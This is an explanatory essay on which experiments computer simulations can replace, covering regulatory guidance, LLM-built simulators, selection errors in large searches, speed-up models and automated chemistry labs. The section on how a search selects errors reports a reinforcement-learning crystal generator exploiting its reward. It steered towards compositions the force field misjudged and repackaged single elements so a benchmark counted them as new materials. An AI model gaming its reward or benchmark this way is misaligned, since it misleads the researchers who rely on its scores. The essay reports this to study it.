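Regulators assess a model for a specific use, not for its accuracy in general. The FDA's 2023 guidance on simulations of medical devices, which draws on the engineering standard ASME V&V 40, starts with the context of use, meaning the question the model will help to answer and its role in answering it. The developer then considers how much the decision depends on the model rather than on other evidence, and how much harm a wrong decision could do. The more the decision depends on the model and the worse the possible harm, the more verification and validation the developer should provide.

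The 2008 decision depended almost entirely on the simulator, but a mistake would have affected only a small number of volunteers under medical supervision. If a company used the same simulations to justify selling an algorithm for children to use at home overnight, an episode of low blood sugar that the algorithm missed could kill a child, with no nurse there to notice. The simulator could therefore be credible enough to justify a small supervised trial but nowhere near credible enough to justify home use.

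Under a plan from April 2025, the FDA aims to make animal tests the exception in drug safety testing within three to five years, starting with monoclonal antibodies, a large class of protein drugs. *FDA Renamed 'Animal' Out of the Rulebook. Now Comes the Hard Part* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) cites agency figures that a typical antibody programme uses 144 primates, each costing up to $50,000. The primates for one programme can therefore cost as much as $7.2 million.

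Draft guidance followed in March 2026. According to Nexithon Technologies, a developer has to define the context of use, explain why the method is relevant to human biology and show that its results are reproducible. The guidance does not list approved methods.

In September 2026 the agency issued a rule that replaces "animal tests" in its drug regulations with "nonclinical tests", a term that covers computer models. FDA (2026) says the rule neither bans animal studies nor changes the standard of evidence. A company therefore no longer has to argue that a simulation can count as a safety test, but it still has to show that the simulation is good enough. The agency also published 25 examples of how developers have used non-animal methods.

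Getting a new method accepted is still slow. In September 2026 the company Emulate submitted its full evidence for a chip containing living human liver cells, which is an experiment rather than a simulation. In tests on 27 known drugs, the chip detected 87% of those that harm the liver and raised no false alarms. The FDA had not decided by mid-October. Even a perfect score on 27 drugs would be consistent with an error rate of up to about 10%, and the same limit would apply to a simulated liver tested on so few drugs.

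Experts quoted in RAPS's *Experts say FDA’s plan to reduce animal testing is already seeing success* think the plan had an impact in its first year, but they see difficulties in scaling it up and in getting regulators abroad to adopt similar rules. If one large country still requires an animal test, a company that sells its drug worldwide has to run the test anyway, so no animals are saved.

### Could AI write such a simulator?

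An AI agent could easily program the diabetes simulator today, because its equations are public. Choosing suitable equations for a system that nobody has modelled is harder. Holt, Ruiz Luyten and colleagues (2025), in *G-Sim*, describe a method that divides this work between a language model and a conventional fitting program:

1. The language model reads a description of the system and writes the simulator's code. It decides which parts to include and how they affect one another, but leaves the numerical parameters open.
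2. The fitting program estimates those parameters from data. It can use an evolutionary search, which looks for the single best set of values, or simulation-based inference, which trains a neural network on many simulated runs to judge which values could have produced the data.
3. The system compares the simulator with other data and describes the errors in words, for example that it puts too many patients in intensive care at weekends. The language model then revises the code, and the cycle repeats.

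This division makes sense because language models contain a lot of knowledge about how things work but are unreliable at estimating exact quantities. The University of Cambridge team tested G-Sim on an epidemic, a supply chain and a hospital with a limited number of beds. The errors below measure how far the predicted range of outcomes was from the true one, and they can't be compared between columns.

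| Method | Epidemic | Supply chain | Hospital beds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network (transformer) | 3.30 | 2.29 | 199 |
| Language model's first attempt, no fitting | 1.17 | 2.63 | 102 |
| G-Sim with evolutionary search | 0.41 | 1.55 | 101 |
| G-Sim with simulation-based inference | 0.35 | 1.22 | 5.2 |

The language model's first attempt beat the neural network on the epidemic and hospital tasks. Fitting and revision then cut its error on the epidemic task by about two-thirds, but on the hospital task only simulation-based inference made a large difference. The supply chain results varied so much over five runs that G-Sim's lead there could be due to chance.

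G-Sim's simulators can also simulate conditions missing from the data. Holt and colleagues simulated lockdowns by cutting the infection rate to between 5 and 30% of its normal value. Although the data included no lockdowns, G-Sim correctly predicted later and smaller peaks. The neural network could not be tested this way because it has no infection rate to change. In another test, Holt and colleagues used G-Sim to search for the cheapest combination of extra beds and a 20-day lockdown. The result had the right number of beds, 2,500, but started the lockdown on day 15 instead of day 10, for a total cost 12% above the true minimum.

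All the "true" answers came from simulators that the researchers had written by hand. The epidemic was an extended version of a textbook model and the supply chain was a well-known classroom game, so the language model's training data probably included descriptions of both. These tests show that it can recall a suitable structure and adapt it, but not that it can find one that nobody has written down. Holt and colleagues also warn that simulation-based inference gives reliable error bars only if the simulator's structure is right. With the 2008 diabetes model, for example, it could have given narrow ranges for all 26 parameters without showing that the model left out insulin's stronger effect at low glucose.

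#### When two simulators fit the same data

Even a simulator with the right structure can be wrong if the data do not determine its parameters, a problem known as non-identifiability. Suppose a simulator predicts a patient's response by multiplying two parameters, a and b, and every measurement gives ab = 6. Then a = 2 and b = 3 fit perfectly, and so do a = 3 and b = 2. If a drug then raises a by 1, the first version predicts 3 × 3 = 9 and the second predicts 4 × 2 = 8.

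To tell the two versions apart, somebody has to measure a or b separately, as the tracer studies did for the liver and the tissues, or give the drug and see what happens. More measurements of the same kind would not help, and neither would a held-out test, because both versions would pass it. A more capable AI would have the same problem, since the data fit both versions.

Dalla Man and colleagues ran into this problem when they studied how insulin acts at low glucose. They had data from 32 patients whose glucose had been deliberately lowered to 50 mg/dL, but no tracer measurements. They could not separate the liver's output of glucose from the tissues' use of it, so they had to check their new equation in a simpler model that combines the two. An AI agent could not have separated them with those data either, but it could have searched for other sets of equations that fitted the data equally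 well and worked out which new measurement would best distinguish between them.

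## Which experiments simulations can replace

The diabetes simulator replaced an experiment even though its equations are crude compared with those of quantum mechanics. Knowing the basic laws is therefore only part of what lets a simulation take an experiment's place. The seven cases suggest six conditions:

1. Scientists know the laws that govern the system at the scale they care about.
2. They can afford the computation.
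3. They can measure everything the program needs as input.
4. Somebody has tested the simulator on cases like the new one.
5. Those tests used measurements that played no part in building the simulator.
6. The remaining error is too small to change the decision.

The table gives rough judgements of how well each case meets them and, in the last column, of whether somebody could act on the result without running the experiment.

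| Case | Laws known | Computation affordable | Inputs measurable | Tested on similar cases | Independent measurements | Error tolerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density functionals for small molecules | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Few | Often |
| Simulation software built or run by agents | Usually | Yes | Partly | Partly | Rarely used | Unknown |
| Learned force fields for minerals | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Sometimes |
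| Predicted crystals | For stability, not synthesis | Partly | Partly | Partly | Few | No |
| Drug binding | Yes | Partly | Mostly | For familiar proteins | Yes, but noisy | Rarely |
| Virtual cells | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | No |
| Diabetes simulator | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Mostly later | For one decision |

No case meets all six criteria. The diabetes simulator was adequate despite gaps in the fourth and fifth columns because it only had to justify a small, supervised trial.

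### From small molecules to whole bodies

Measurements of the energies of small molecules are the easiest to replace. For molecules of a dozen light atoms, chemists already accept coupled cluster calculations in place of measurements when they test other methods. More computing would extend this to larger molecules. Coupled cluster is often unreliable for transition metal compounds. They need better methods, which AI agents might help to develop, and some new measurements to check those methods.

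The volume and stiffness of simple crystals come next. *Assessing the Reliability of Foundational Machine Learning Potentials* (2026) applied learned force fields to a public database of measured crystals, letting the atoms settle into their nearest low-energy positions. M3GNet, one of these force fields, had failed in most of the mineral simulations, but here it closely reproduced the volumes of most of the crystals, probably because settling is much easier to simulate than motion at a realistic temperature. The simulations also revealed two previously unreported errors in the database.

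Stiffness is harder for the networks to predict, but DFT often gets it right. A materials scientist can therefore run DFT on the crystal directly or use more computing to produce better training data. AI labour could help find the gaps in that data. *Proof-Carrying Materials* (2026) looked for compositions that CHGNet, another older force field, handles badly. For 18 of them, the forces from DFT were typically 11.6 times as large as CHGNet's.

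The strength of a steel beam depends on the size, shape and orientation of its crystal grains. The think tank IFP identifies the link between this microstructure and a material's properties as the main bottleneck for structural materials, and proposes that automated laboratories measure it. More simulated data can help predict the properties of some complex materials. *Omics-scale polymer computational database transferable to real-world artificial intelligence applications* (2025) describes models that learn from simulated polymers and are then adjusted to measurements. In 635 of 2,623 pairings of a simulated property with a measured one, or about a quarter, the models' error on the measured property fell notably as the simulated database grew.

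Experiments that compare how tightly similar drug molecules bind fall in the middle of the order. Free energy perturbation, which calculates these differences in binding, has a typical error of over 1 kcal/mol. That is often larger than the differences between the molecules a chemist is choosing among. Longer simulations would reduce the random error, and better force fields would also help. Agents could prepare each protein more carefully than a busy chemist does. But chemists would still need some assays to find out how large the error is for an unfamiliar protein.

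Synthesis experiments are harder to replace with simulations because chemists have no general theory of which recipe will produce a crystal, and they often do not know which impurities or details of the heating affected the result. More computing could add temperature and disorder to the stability calculations, but the missing recipes would still have to come from experiments, including records of failed ones. IFP notes that making a new functional material, such as a semiconductor, can take years and may require new equipment.

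Cell responses are even harder to simulate. More AI labour has brought diminishing returns, and researchers mainly lack measurements from different kinds of cell. Some necessary measurements are not yet possible. According to IFP, cell biologists still lack good tools for following many kinds of molecule in a cell as they interact over time. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) contrasts biomedicine with mathematics, where a computer can often check an answer as soon as an AI system produces it. Biomedical tests are slow and costly, and each gives only part of the answer.

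Whole-body toxicity tests are the hardest to replace, because a drug can do harm in ways the model doesn't include, and the harm may be too rare to measure easily. If a drug seriously injures one patient in 10,000, a company would have to treat about 30,000 patients for a 95% chance of seeing even one case. A simulator's prediction that the drug is safe would be just as hard to confirm. Finding unknown causes of harm requires new measurements in tissue, animals or people.

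### How a search selects errors

This order applies when a scientist asks about one substance at a time. An AI agent is more likely to run a simulator on a million candidates and pick the best, which makes the simulator's errors more harmful.

Suppose the candidates' true quality follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the simulator's errors follow the same curve, independently of quality. Each score is the candidate's quality plus the error, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of a million values from a bell curve is typically 4.86 standard deviations above the average, so the best score is about 4.86 × 1.41 = 6.9. Half the variation in the scores comes from error, so the top-scoring candidate's true quality is on average half its score, or about 3.4.

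*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a general formula for this gap. When the errors average zero, the best candidate's score exceeds its true value by

(1 − h²) × σ × κ,

where h² is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences, σ is the standard deviation of the scores, and κ is how many standard deviations the best candidate typically lies above the average. In the example, this is 0.5 × 1.41 × 4.86, or about 3.4.

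Smith and Winkler showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) that we should expect this disappointment even when the estimates are unbiased, because choosing the highest estimate favours candidates whose estimates are too high by chance. They proposed a Bayesian correction, which in this example halves every score. This removes the expected overestimate of the winner's quality but doesn't change the ranking. The ranking changes only if the simulator is known to be less reliable for some candidates, whose scores then shrink more.

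If the errors follow a bell curve, a wider search still finds better candidates. The best of 100 candidates has a true quality of about 1.8 and the best of a million about 3.4, although the amount by which the score overstates quality grows equally. This may not hold if a few errors are enormous. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that when extreme errors are common enough, a higher score can go with lower quality. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that in many such cases, pushing the search to its limit gives a result no better than not searching.

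Drug chemists have met this problem in docking, a fast method that fits molecules into a protein's binding site and scores them. *Modeling the expansion of virtual screening libraries* (Lyu, Irwin and Shoichet, 2023) describes a screen of 1.3 billion molecules in which over 98% of the top 100 had hydrogen atoms in the wrong places, which made their scores too good. Such errors almost disappeared below the top 100,000. If one molecule in 100,000 gets a falsely good score, a library of a million contains 10 of them and a library of a billion contains 10,000, enough to fill a shortlist of 100. Lyu and colleagues suggest choosing molecules from several ranges of the ranking instead of only the top. In their model of large libraries, this cut the share of false candidates from 100% to between 25 and 50%.

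A program that designs its own candidates can steer towards ones that the simulation gets wrong, which a fixed library might not contain. Prakash, Höllmer and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on the Discrete Composition Channel of a Crystal Generator*, rewarded a program for designing crystals that a learned force field rated as stable. The program moved towards compositions where the force field's energies were absurdly low. In another run, it repacked single elements, such as magnesium, into new arrangements that the benchmark counted as new materials. The benchmark success rate rose from 13.4% to 37.6%, but more than half of the successes were these repackings.

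Prakash and colleagues added a rule each time they found the program exploiting the reward. For instance, they penalised single elements and ignored compositions with fewer than 12 known competitors near the hull. The success rate then reached 45.5%. DFT agreed with the force field on 63 of the 67 structures they checked, although this comparison can't detect errors in DFT itself.

Predictions for generated drug molecules show the same weakness. In *PMO-Dock* (2026), 55.7% of the top-scoring generated molecules passed a set of checks for physically plausible docked positions, compared with 77.3% of known drug-like molecules docked the same way. In *PairIT* (2026), two models that predict whether a molecule blocks the Alzheimer's target BACE1 agreed on 83.5% of ordinary test molecules but only 63.0% of generated ones. At least one model must be wrong wherever they disagree, so an error rate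 measured on ordinary molecules would understate the errors on generated ones.

### What a few measurements add

Measuring the candidates the simulator ranks highest reduces much of the damage from its errors. The table continues the example with a million candidates, assuming exact measurements. It also includes a much worse simulator, whose errors have a standard deviation of 3.

| Method | True quality, errors of 1 | True quality, errors of 3 |
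|---|---|---|
| Measure 100 candidates at random, keep the best | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Take the simulator's first choice without measuring it | 3.4 | 1.5 |
| Measure the simulator's top 10, keep the best | 4.3 | 2.9 |
| Measure the simulator's top 100, keep the best | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| Find the best of the million | 4.9 | 4.9 |

With the better simulator, 100 measurements recover most of what its errors would have lost. With the worse one, acting on the simulation alone gives a poorer result than measuring 100 candidates at random, but the simulation is still useful for choosing what to measure.

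Measurements can do more if they also guide the search. McDonald, Koscher and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization over Multiple Experimental Fidelities Accelerates Automated Discovery of Drug Molecules*, combined three tests of a molecule: docking, a laboratory test at one concentration, and a full series of concentrations. They set the relative costs at 0.01, 0.2 and 1. Each round had three steps:

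1. A statistical model predicts how every molecule would do on each test and how uncertain each prediction is.
2. The program spends a fixed budget on the combinations of molecule and test that it expects to help most in finding a potent drug.
3. The model learns from the results, including which kinds of molecule have trustworthy docking scores.

McDonald and colleagues used the method to look for new inhibitors of histone deacetylases, enzymes that help control which genes are active. The system docked more than 3,500 molecules, and robots made and tested over 120. The researchers then made a few by hand for the full test. They found several inhibitors that work at concentrations below 1 micromolar and lack the chemical group that makes existing ones hard to use safely.

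The researchers also replayed searches on published data to estimate how much the method saves. For one immune protein, the method found the best inhibitors about 30% faster than the next best method. An ordinary sequence of screens did better when the cheap and expensive tests agreed closely, and using only the expensive test worked best when they hardly agreed. These comparisons are somewhat artificial because the researchers calculated the single-concentration results from the full ones.

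Cheap simulations can also waste money. In *Best Practices for Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization in Materials and Molecular Research*, Sabanza-Gil, Barbano and colleagues (2024) found maximum savings of 56 to 68% from combining a cheap source with the real test on three chemistry and materials problems. When they made the cheap source in one problem less accurate and set its cost at half that of the real test, one version of the method did worse than using the real test alone. They recommend a cheap source that costs less than a tenth as much as the real test and accounts for over 80% of the variation in its results. Docking is far less accurate than that, but it may have helped McDonald and colleagues because it cost only a hundredth as much as the full test and their model learned when its results were reliable.

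A few measurements can also correct a simulation of the wrong quantity. DFT can calculate how strongly a molecule sticks to a tidy surface, but a working catalyst has a rough surface on which many reaction steps take place. Yahagi, Obuchi and colleagues (2025), in *Transfer learning from first-principles calculations to experiments with chemistry-informed domain transformation*, linked the two with a rule from chemistry,

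measured barrier = a × calculated sticking energy + b,

and estimated a and b from 10 to 13 measured catalysts. They converted a large DFT database in this way and trained a neural network on it. Its error was about a tenth of that of a network trained only on over 100 measurements. The gain may be less impressive than it sounds, because the measured barriers typically varied by only 7% from their average, so guessing the average every time would also have been fairly accurate.

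Real measurements are especially important for choosing between simulators. *What a Drop Reveals* (2026) compared methods for estimating a soft object's stiffness from a video of it being dropped. The methods that did best on simulated videos tended to do worst on real ones. Testing the methods on four real objects of known stiffness worked much better than testing them on simulated videos, but it identified the best method for the remaining objects only about 66% of the time.

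Getting results during the search, instead of only at the end, also helps. In *WingBench* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), optimisation programs and AI agents designed aircraft wings using a fast neural network and up to 32 detailed airflow simulations. The network often gave high scores to wings that the detailed simulation could not process, and about 60% of the requests for a detailed simulation returned no score. Feedback helped the optimisation programs recommend usable wings when it changed the designs they proposed next. The study used detailed simulations in place of measurements, so it tests the search strategy but not the accuracy of the network or the detailed simulation.

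### Screening without substitution

Proponents of AI-written simulators can reply that fully replacing experiments hardly matters if screening already makes most of them unnecessary. The worked example supports this reply. A laboratory choosing at random would need roughly 300,000 measurements to match the result of measuring the better simulator's top 100, and more than 4,000 to match the worse simulator's.

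Screening also places fewer demands on a simulator. According to *Performance of universal machine learning potentials in global optimization* (2026), a force field used to find a compound's most stable structure has to keep at least one good candidate on a manageable shortlist, so that DFT can identify it, without filling the list with unphysical structures. *Global properties of the energy landscape* (2025) found such structures in every learned force field it tested, which is one reason to check the shortlist with a different method.

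*The impact of library size and scale of testing on virtual screening* (2025) describes a drug screen that docked 1.7 billion molecules against a bacterial enzyme and tested 1,521 of them in the laboratory. The hit rate was twice that of an earlier screen of 99 million molecules, and the hits were more potent. The false candidates that Lyu and colleagues found at the very top of such lists evidently do not make the rest of the list useless. The earlier hit rate is uncertain, however, because that screen tested only 44 molecules, and the 2025 study found that hit rates became stable only after several hundred tests.

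*AI is a viable alternative to high throughput screening* (2024) covers 318 projects that used a neural network from the company Atomwise. High-throughput screening uses robots to test large collections of existing compounds. The network instead selects from much larger catalogues of compounds that suppliers can make on request. If a company skips the robotic screen and physically tests only the compounds the network selects, the simulation has replaced most of the experiments at that stage.

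The reply is therefore strong where there are many candidates and each needs only a quick test. But nobody would have run most of the experiments that screening saves, since no laboratory would have tested 1.7 billion molecules. A laboratory may run as many tests as before and get more successes from them. Screening also does little to shorten the tests that every surviving candidate must pass, such as those for safety in people.

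## How much faster discovery could go

The tests that every surviving candidate must pass also limit how much faster a whole project can go. Suppose experiments take a fraction f of a project's time. Simulation replaces a share r of that time, and AI makes the rest of the work, such as reading, planning and analysis, s times faster. Then

speed-up = 1/[(1 − f)/s + f(1 − r)].

Suppose a 100-week project spends half its time on experiments, and s is 100. The other work shrinks from 50 weeks to half a week. If the team still runs every experiment, the project takes 50.5 weeks, which is about twice as fast. If simulation replaces 90% of the experimental time, the project takes 5.5 weeks, which is about 18 times as fast.

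| Time spent on experiments | None replaced | Half replaced | 90% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.8 | 9.3 | 36 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 3.9 | 18 |
| 90% | 1.1 | 2.2 | 11 |

Faster thinking and better simulators speed up research much more together than separately. If simulation replaced 90% of the experimental time and the other work went no faster, the 100-week project would still take 55 weeks. A laboratory that used only an AI assistant one year and only a simulator the next could conclude that neither does more than double its speed. Making the AI more capable also soon adds little on its own. With no experiments replaced, raising s from 100 to 1,000 increases the speed-up only from 1.98 to 2.00.

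People can easily overestimate r because it measures time, not the number of experiments, and screening mostly eliminates short tests. If a project has nine tests that take a week each and one that takes a year, replacing the nine short tests removes 90% of the experiments but only 15% of the experimental time.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that work happens in sequence, but laboratories run many experiments side by side. Replacing 90 of a project's 100 one-week experiments saves 90 weeks if each experiment depends on the one before, but it saves money and no time if the laboratory can run all 100 at once.

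Better choices can also reduce the number of experiments needed. If an agent chooses well enough to halve that number, the effect is the same as replacing half the experiments with simulations. But simulations and AI agents also lead to experiments that nobody would otherwise have run. These can lengthen a project while making its results more valuable, and the formula counts only the time.

It also assumes that the simulations are right. If half of all attempts that rely on simulation reach a wrong answer and have to be repeated, the average project needs two attempts, and the speed-up falls from 18 to 9.

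### Thinking instead of experimenting

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicts that AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. He imagines millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner, directing experiments as well as analysing data. He names three main things that would slow their laboratory work: biological data are often too ambiguous for researchers to isolate one effect from thousands of others, cells and animals grow at a fixed speed, and living things are so complex that it is hard to change one part with predictable results.

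Amodei still expects a tenfold speed-up because he thinks a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of progress in biology. His examples include genome sequencing and the gene-editing tool CRISPR. The same few people often make such discoveries, often years after they became possible. Biologists knew about CRISPR in bacteria in the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

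However, part of that delay was spent on experiments the discovery needed. In 2007, researchers at the food company Danisco and their colleagues showed that CRISPR protects bacteria from viruses, and in 2011 another group found a second RNA molecule that the system needs to cut DNA. A cleverer biologist in 1990 might have run those experiments sooner but could hardly have made the discovery without them.

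Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical of 100 years in one, even though the average pace would be at least as fast in the first case. He reasons that some experiments have to follow one another, so a project needs a minimum number of rounds however many experiments run in parallel. One year may be too short for those rounds. In the formula, with f at 0.5 and s at 100, a tenfold speed-up requires saving 81% of the experimental time. Amodei expects the savings to come mainly from better methods and parallel work, and mentions simulation only briefly.

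McCarty, in *Levers for Biological Progress*, replies that many of the bottlenecks in biology are physical. Cloning a piece of DNA and putting it into cells takes up to a week, and human cells divide only about once a day. Some of these steps can be made faster. The bacterium *E. coli*, which biologists use to copy DNA, divides every 20 minutes, but a species from a salt marsh in Georgia divides every 9.4 minutes. McCarty estimates that doubling the growth rate could take a day or two off many experiments, which would be a real gain but far less than a tenfold speedup.

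Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, expect experiments to slow AI down much less. Their book's website answers the question *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* with an analogy. If a shopping trip takes three hours and two of them are spent on horseback, a car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the trip to 1.2 hours, a speed-up of only 2.5. This is the same arithmetic as in the formula. But they argue that a good enough thinker can also shorten the last hour:

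- It can find the answer in old observations and skip the test.
- It can replace a slow test with a faster one, or with many quick and less reliable ones in parallel.
- It can combine several tests into one and untangle the results afterwards.
- It can build something that works whichever of its best guesses is right.

The historical examples give mixed support. The Human Genome Project finished in 13 years instead of 15, a speed-up of only 1.15 times. Most of the mapping happened in the last two years, so the pace at the end was at least five times the earlier average. But the faster pace came from improved methods and equipment, which sped up the physical measurements without replacing them.

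Einstein is a better example. Yudkowsky and Soares say that general relativity wasn't tested on new data for eight years, until the 1919 eclipse, and that the delay blocked no real progress because the theory already explained a known oddity in Mercury's orbit. In 1911, eight years before the eclipse, Einstein predicted only half the correct bending of starlight. He corrected this by 1915 without the eclipse measurement, which supports their argument, but anyone who had acted on the 1911 figure would have been wrong.

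Their last suggestion works when it is easy to prepare for more than one outcome. Engineers could give an early navigation satellite two clock settings, one with Einstein's correction and one without, and keep whichever worked. But a doctor can't give a patient two incompatible drugs at once.

How far thinking can replace experiments depends mostly on whether existing data contain the answer. They often do for the energy of a small molecule, but not when two models of a patient fit all the measurements equally well. *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes the objection that AI would supply so much intellectual labour that nobody can be confident these bottlenecks are unavoidable. This is a fair reply to the claim that discovery can never go 100 times faster, but it gives no reason to expect a specific way around a given bottleneck by a given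 date.

### Validation as the bottleneck

According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), AI agents make ideas abundant and cheap to produce, but testing them remains slow and expensive. The researchers interviewed for the paper think the gap between generating ideas and testing them is widening in most disciplines outside mathematics.

The formula predicts this. Experiments start as half of the work in the 100-week project, but they take up 99% of the project's time once AI has made everything else 100 times faster.

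Google DeepMind's own examples also show how better ideas can save experiments. José Penadés's team at Imperial College London spent most of a decade working out how some superbugs spread antibiotic resistance. In 2024 Google DeepMind's agent Co-Scientist ranked the same explanation first out of five within two days. The team had published a closely related finding in 2023, which probably helped, but Penadés believes the suggestion would have saved years. The team would have spent less time on wrong ideas, though somebody would still have had to test the right one. Gary Peltz of Stanford University used Co-Scientist to look for existing drugs to treat liver scarring. Two of the agent's three picks worked in tests on human liver cells, and neither of Peltz's two did. Five drugs are too few to show that the agent chooses better in general.

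#### Weak links

Economists have built the same idea into models of growth. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) treat production as a set of tasks that all have to be done. Leaving out the weights for each task's importance, total output is

Y = (Y₁^ρ + Y₂^ρ + …)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here σ measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below 1, even infinite output of every other task cannot raise the total above the output of the scarcest one, which they call a weak link. With σ at 0.5, the equation becomes

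Y = 1/(1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + …),

which has the same form as the speed-up formula. If two tasks each have an output of 2, the total is 1. Raising one of them to 200 raises the total to only 1.98, the same doubling as when AI speeds up everything except the experiments.

Jones and Tonetti apply the model to both goods and new ideas. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, compared with a US average of roughly 2% over the past 150 years. If the whole economy becomes like the computer industry, growth explodes, but not until around 2060, when machines take over the last weak links. They also estimate that US private business would have lost 87% of its productivity growth since 1950 if machines had kept improving but taken over no new tasks. By analogy, using AI to replace more kinds of experiment should matter more than improving it at work it already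 does.

The dates are much less certain than the mechanism. The paper is a draft, and its record of which tasks machines took over came from ChatGPT. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a post on the blog Bayesian Investor, predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario, because it predicts earlier automation. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) also attributes most of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks.

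Weak links don't always mean small gains. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a model of AI research, gives the most research that people and unlimited computing power could produce together as

L(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ)),

where L is the number of human researchers and α the share of tasks that AI can do. With σ at 0.5, automating 90% of the tasks allows up to 100 times as much research, partly because all the people can move to the remaining 10%. But that helps only when the remaining tasks are human labour. Ten times as many technicians can't make a cell divide any faster. Models of this kind may therefore be too pessimistic about tasks that people do slowly, which AI could take over, and too optimistic about experiments that nature does slowly.

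### Faster experiments instead of fewer

Laboratories can also save time by speeding up the experiments they still run. If those experiments go e times faster, the last term in the formula becomes f(1 − r)/e. Running every experiment ten times faster saves the same amount of time as replacing 90% of them with simulations, and all the results still come from measurements.

The company Molecule.one has built a robotic chemistry laboratory for AI systems to use. OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026) describes a joint project in which GPT-5.4 looked for ways to improve a reaction that forms carbon–nitrogen bonds, which are common in drugs. The model generated thousands of proposals, and chemists chose four to test. One was to add mild oxidants such as TEMPO, a common laboratory chemical. Molecule.one's AI, Maria, turned the proposals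 into detailed instructions, and the laboratory ran 10,080 reactions in two rounds. The average yield rose from 16.6% to 25.2%. When chemists repeated 14 of the reactions by hand on a larger scale, TEMPO improved 11 of them.

The final recipe takes 18 hours, according to Molecule.one's *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery*. At that rate, 10,080 reactions would take almost 21 years if run one after another, but only 36 hours if run in two rounds, with all the reactions in each round run in parallel. The whole project took three months, so most of that time must have gone on work other than waiting for reactions, such as choosing proposals, preparing chemicals and checking results.

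A simulator would have had to be very good to replace this experiment. *The future of autonomous science may be both human-like and machine-like* explains that GPT-5.4 doubted TEMPO would raise the yield and included it mainly to study how the reaction works. Jastrzebski, who wrote the piece and led the project at Molecule.one, thinks the model would probably have dropped TEMPO if it had been allowed fewer experiments. Cheap experiments let a laboratory test unpromising ideas that screening tends to remove.

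A second project, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon, took 31 days (Сизов, 2026, *Нове відкриття в хімії, засноване на штучному інтелекті*). The AI systems began on 2 October. Within three days they had the idea of joining two common kinds of molecule in one vessel by removing a nitrogen atom, and a detailed plan for doing it. On 12 October Maria took 30 minutes to work out how to run 384 experiments. The robots ran them two days later, and the analysis came six days after that. Almost all had failed because two of the ingredients were incompatible, which neither the chemists nor the AI had noticed beforehand. But one experiment without the problem ingredient had worked, and in the next round 37 of 96 did.

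Planning those 384 experiments 100 times faster would have saved less than 30 minutes of a 31-day project. A simulator that predicted the incompatibility would have saved more than a week. Predicting it may be easier than predicting yields, since the simulator only has to determine whether two chemicals react badly.

#### Where automated laboratories get stuck

Berkeley's A-Lab now repeats experiments roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher, according to *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026), though other chemists disputed the lab's claims of new materials. A jammed rack, a spilled sample or an empty container can still stop the work overnight, and the system then alerts a graduate student, who checks the cameras and tries to fix the problem. People also have to verify the results. If they still did a tenth of the original work at the old speed, and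 the laboratory did the rest 100 times faster, the whole process would be only about nine times as fast.

Some faults are much harder to find than a spill. McCarty quotes the biologist Sam Rodriques, whose lab took six months to discover that a chemical leaking from a rubber gasket was ruining one of its projects. To find the leak, a robot would have had to notice an oily film without being told to look for one.

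Speeding up one step can also make the next one the bottleneck. By October 2025 Molecule.one was running 12,000 reactions a week, but commercial software could not accurately analyse so many unfamiliar products, so the company had to train its own models, according to *How Did a Startup End Up Running World's Largest Microliter-Scale HTE Reaction Campaign?* (2025). Google DeepMind says that automated laboratories are expensive, suit only some fields and can't speed up cells or chemical reactions.

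Faster experiments can also improve the models that might later replace them. Molecule.one compared its model with three PhD chemists at predicting which of 100 reactions would work, all with ingredients absent from the model's training data. About half of the reactions worked. Among the 50 that each predictor rated highest, the success rate was 60% for the chemists and 87% for the model. The company ran this test itself and covered only one type of reaction, but the result suggests that a laboratory that measures quickly could later avoid many failed experiments.

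### The minimum time for a new drug

In drug development, the slowest experiments, human trials, are also the hardest to replace. A new drug might spend roughly five years in laboratory and animal studies, seven in human trials and one in regulatory review.

| Scenario | Laboratory and animals (years) | Trials and review (years) | Total (years) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 5 | 8 | 13 | 1 |
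| Laboratory stage ten times faster | 0.5 | 8 | 8.5 | 1.5 |
| Trials and review also twice as fast | 0.5 | 4 | 4.5 | 2.9 |
| Trials and review finished in a year | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 8.7 |

Amodei thinks something close to the last row is possible for drugs that work very well. Many trials are large, he points out, because the drugs barely work. The number of patients needed in each half of a trial is roughly

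16/d²,

where d is the drug's effect divided by the normal variation between patients. A weak drug with d at 0.2 needs about 400 patients in each half, while a strong one with d at 0.8 needs about 25. If AI designed better drugs, trials could recruit faster and cost less.

But a trial also has to last long enough for the effect to appear. Even if a drug is very effective, nobody can confirm in six months that it slows Alzheimer's disease over two years. Trials also still need many patients to detect rare side effects. Amodei acknowledges that ageing is an especially hard case because it takes decades, and hopes for early measurements that reliably predict the later outcome. Researchers would have to check those predictions against what happened to people as they aged.

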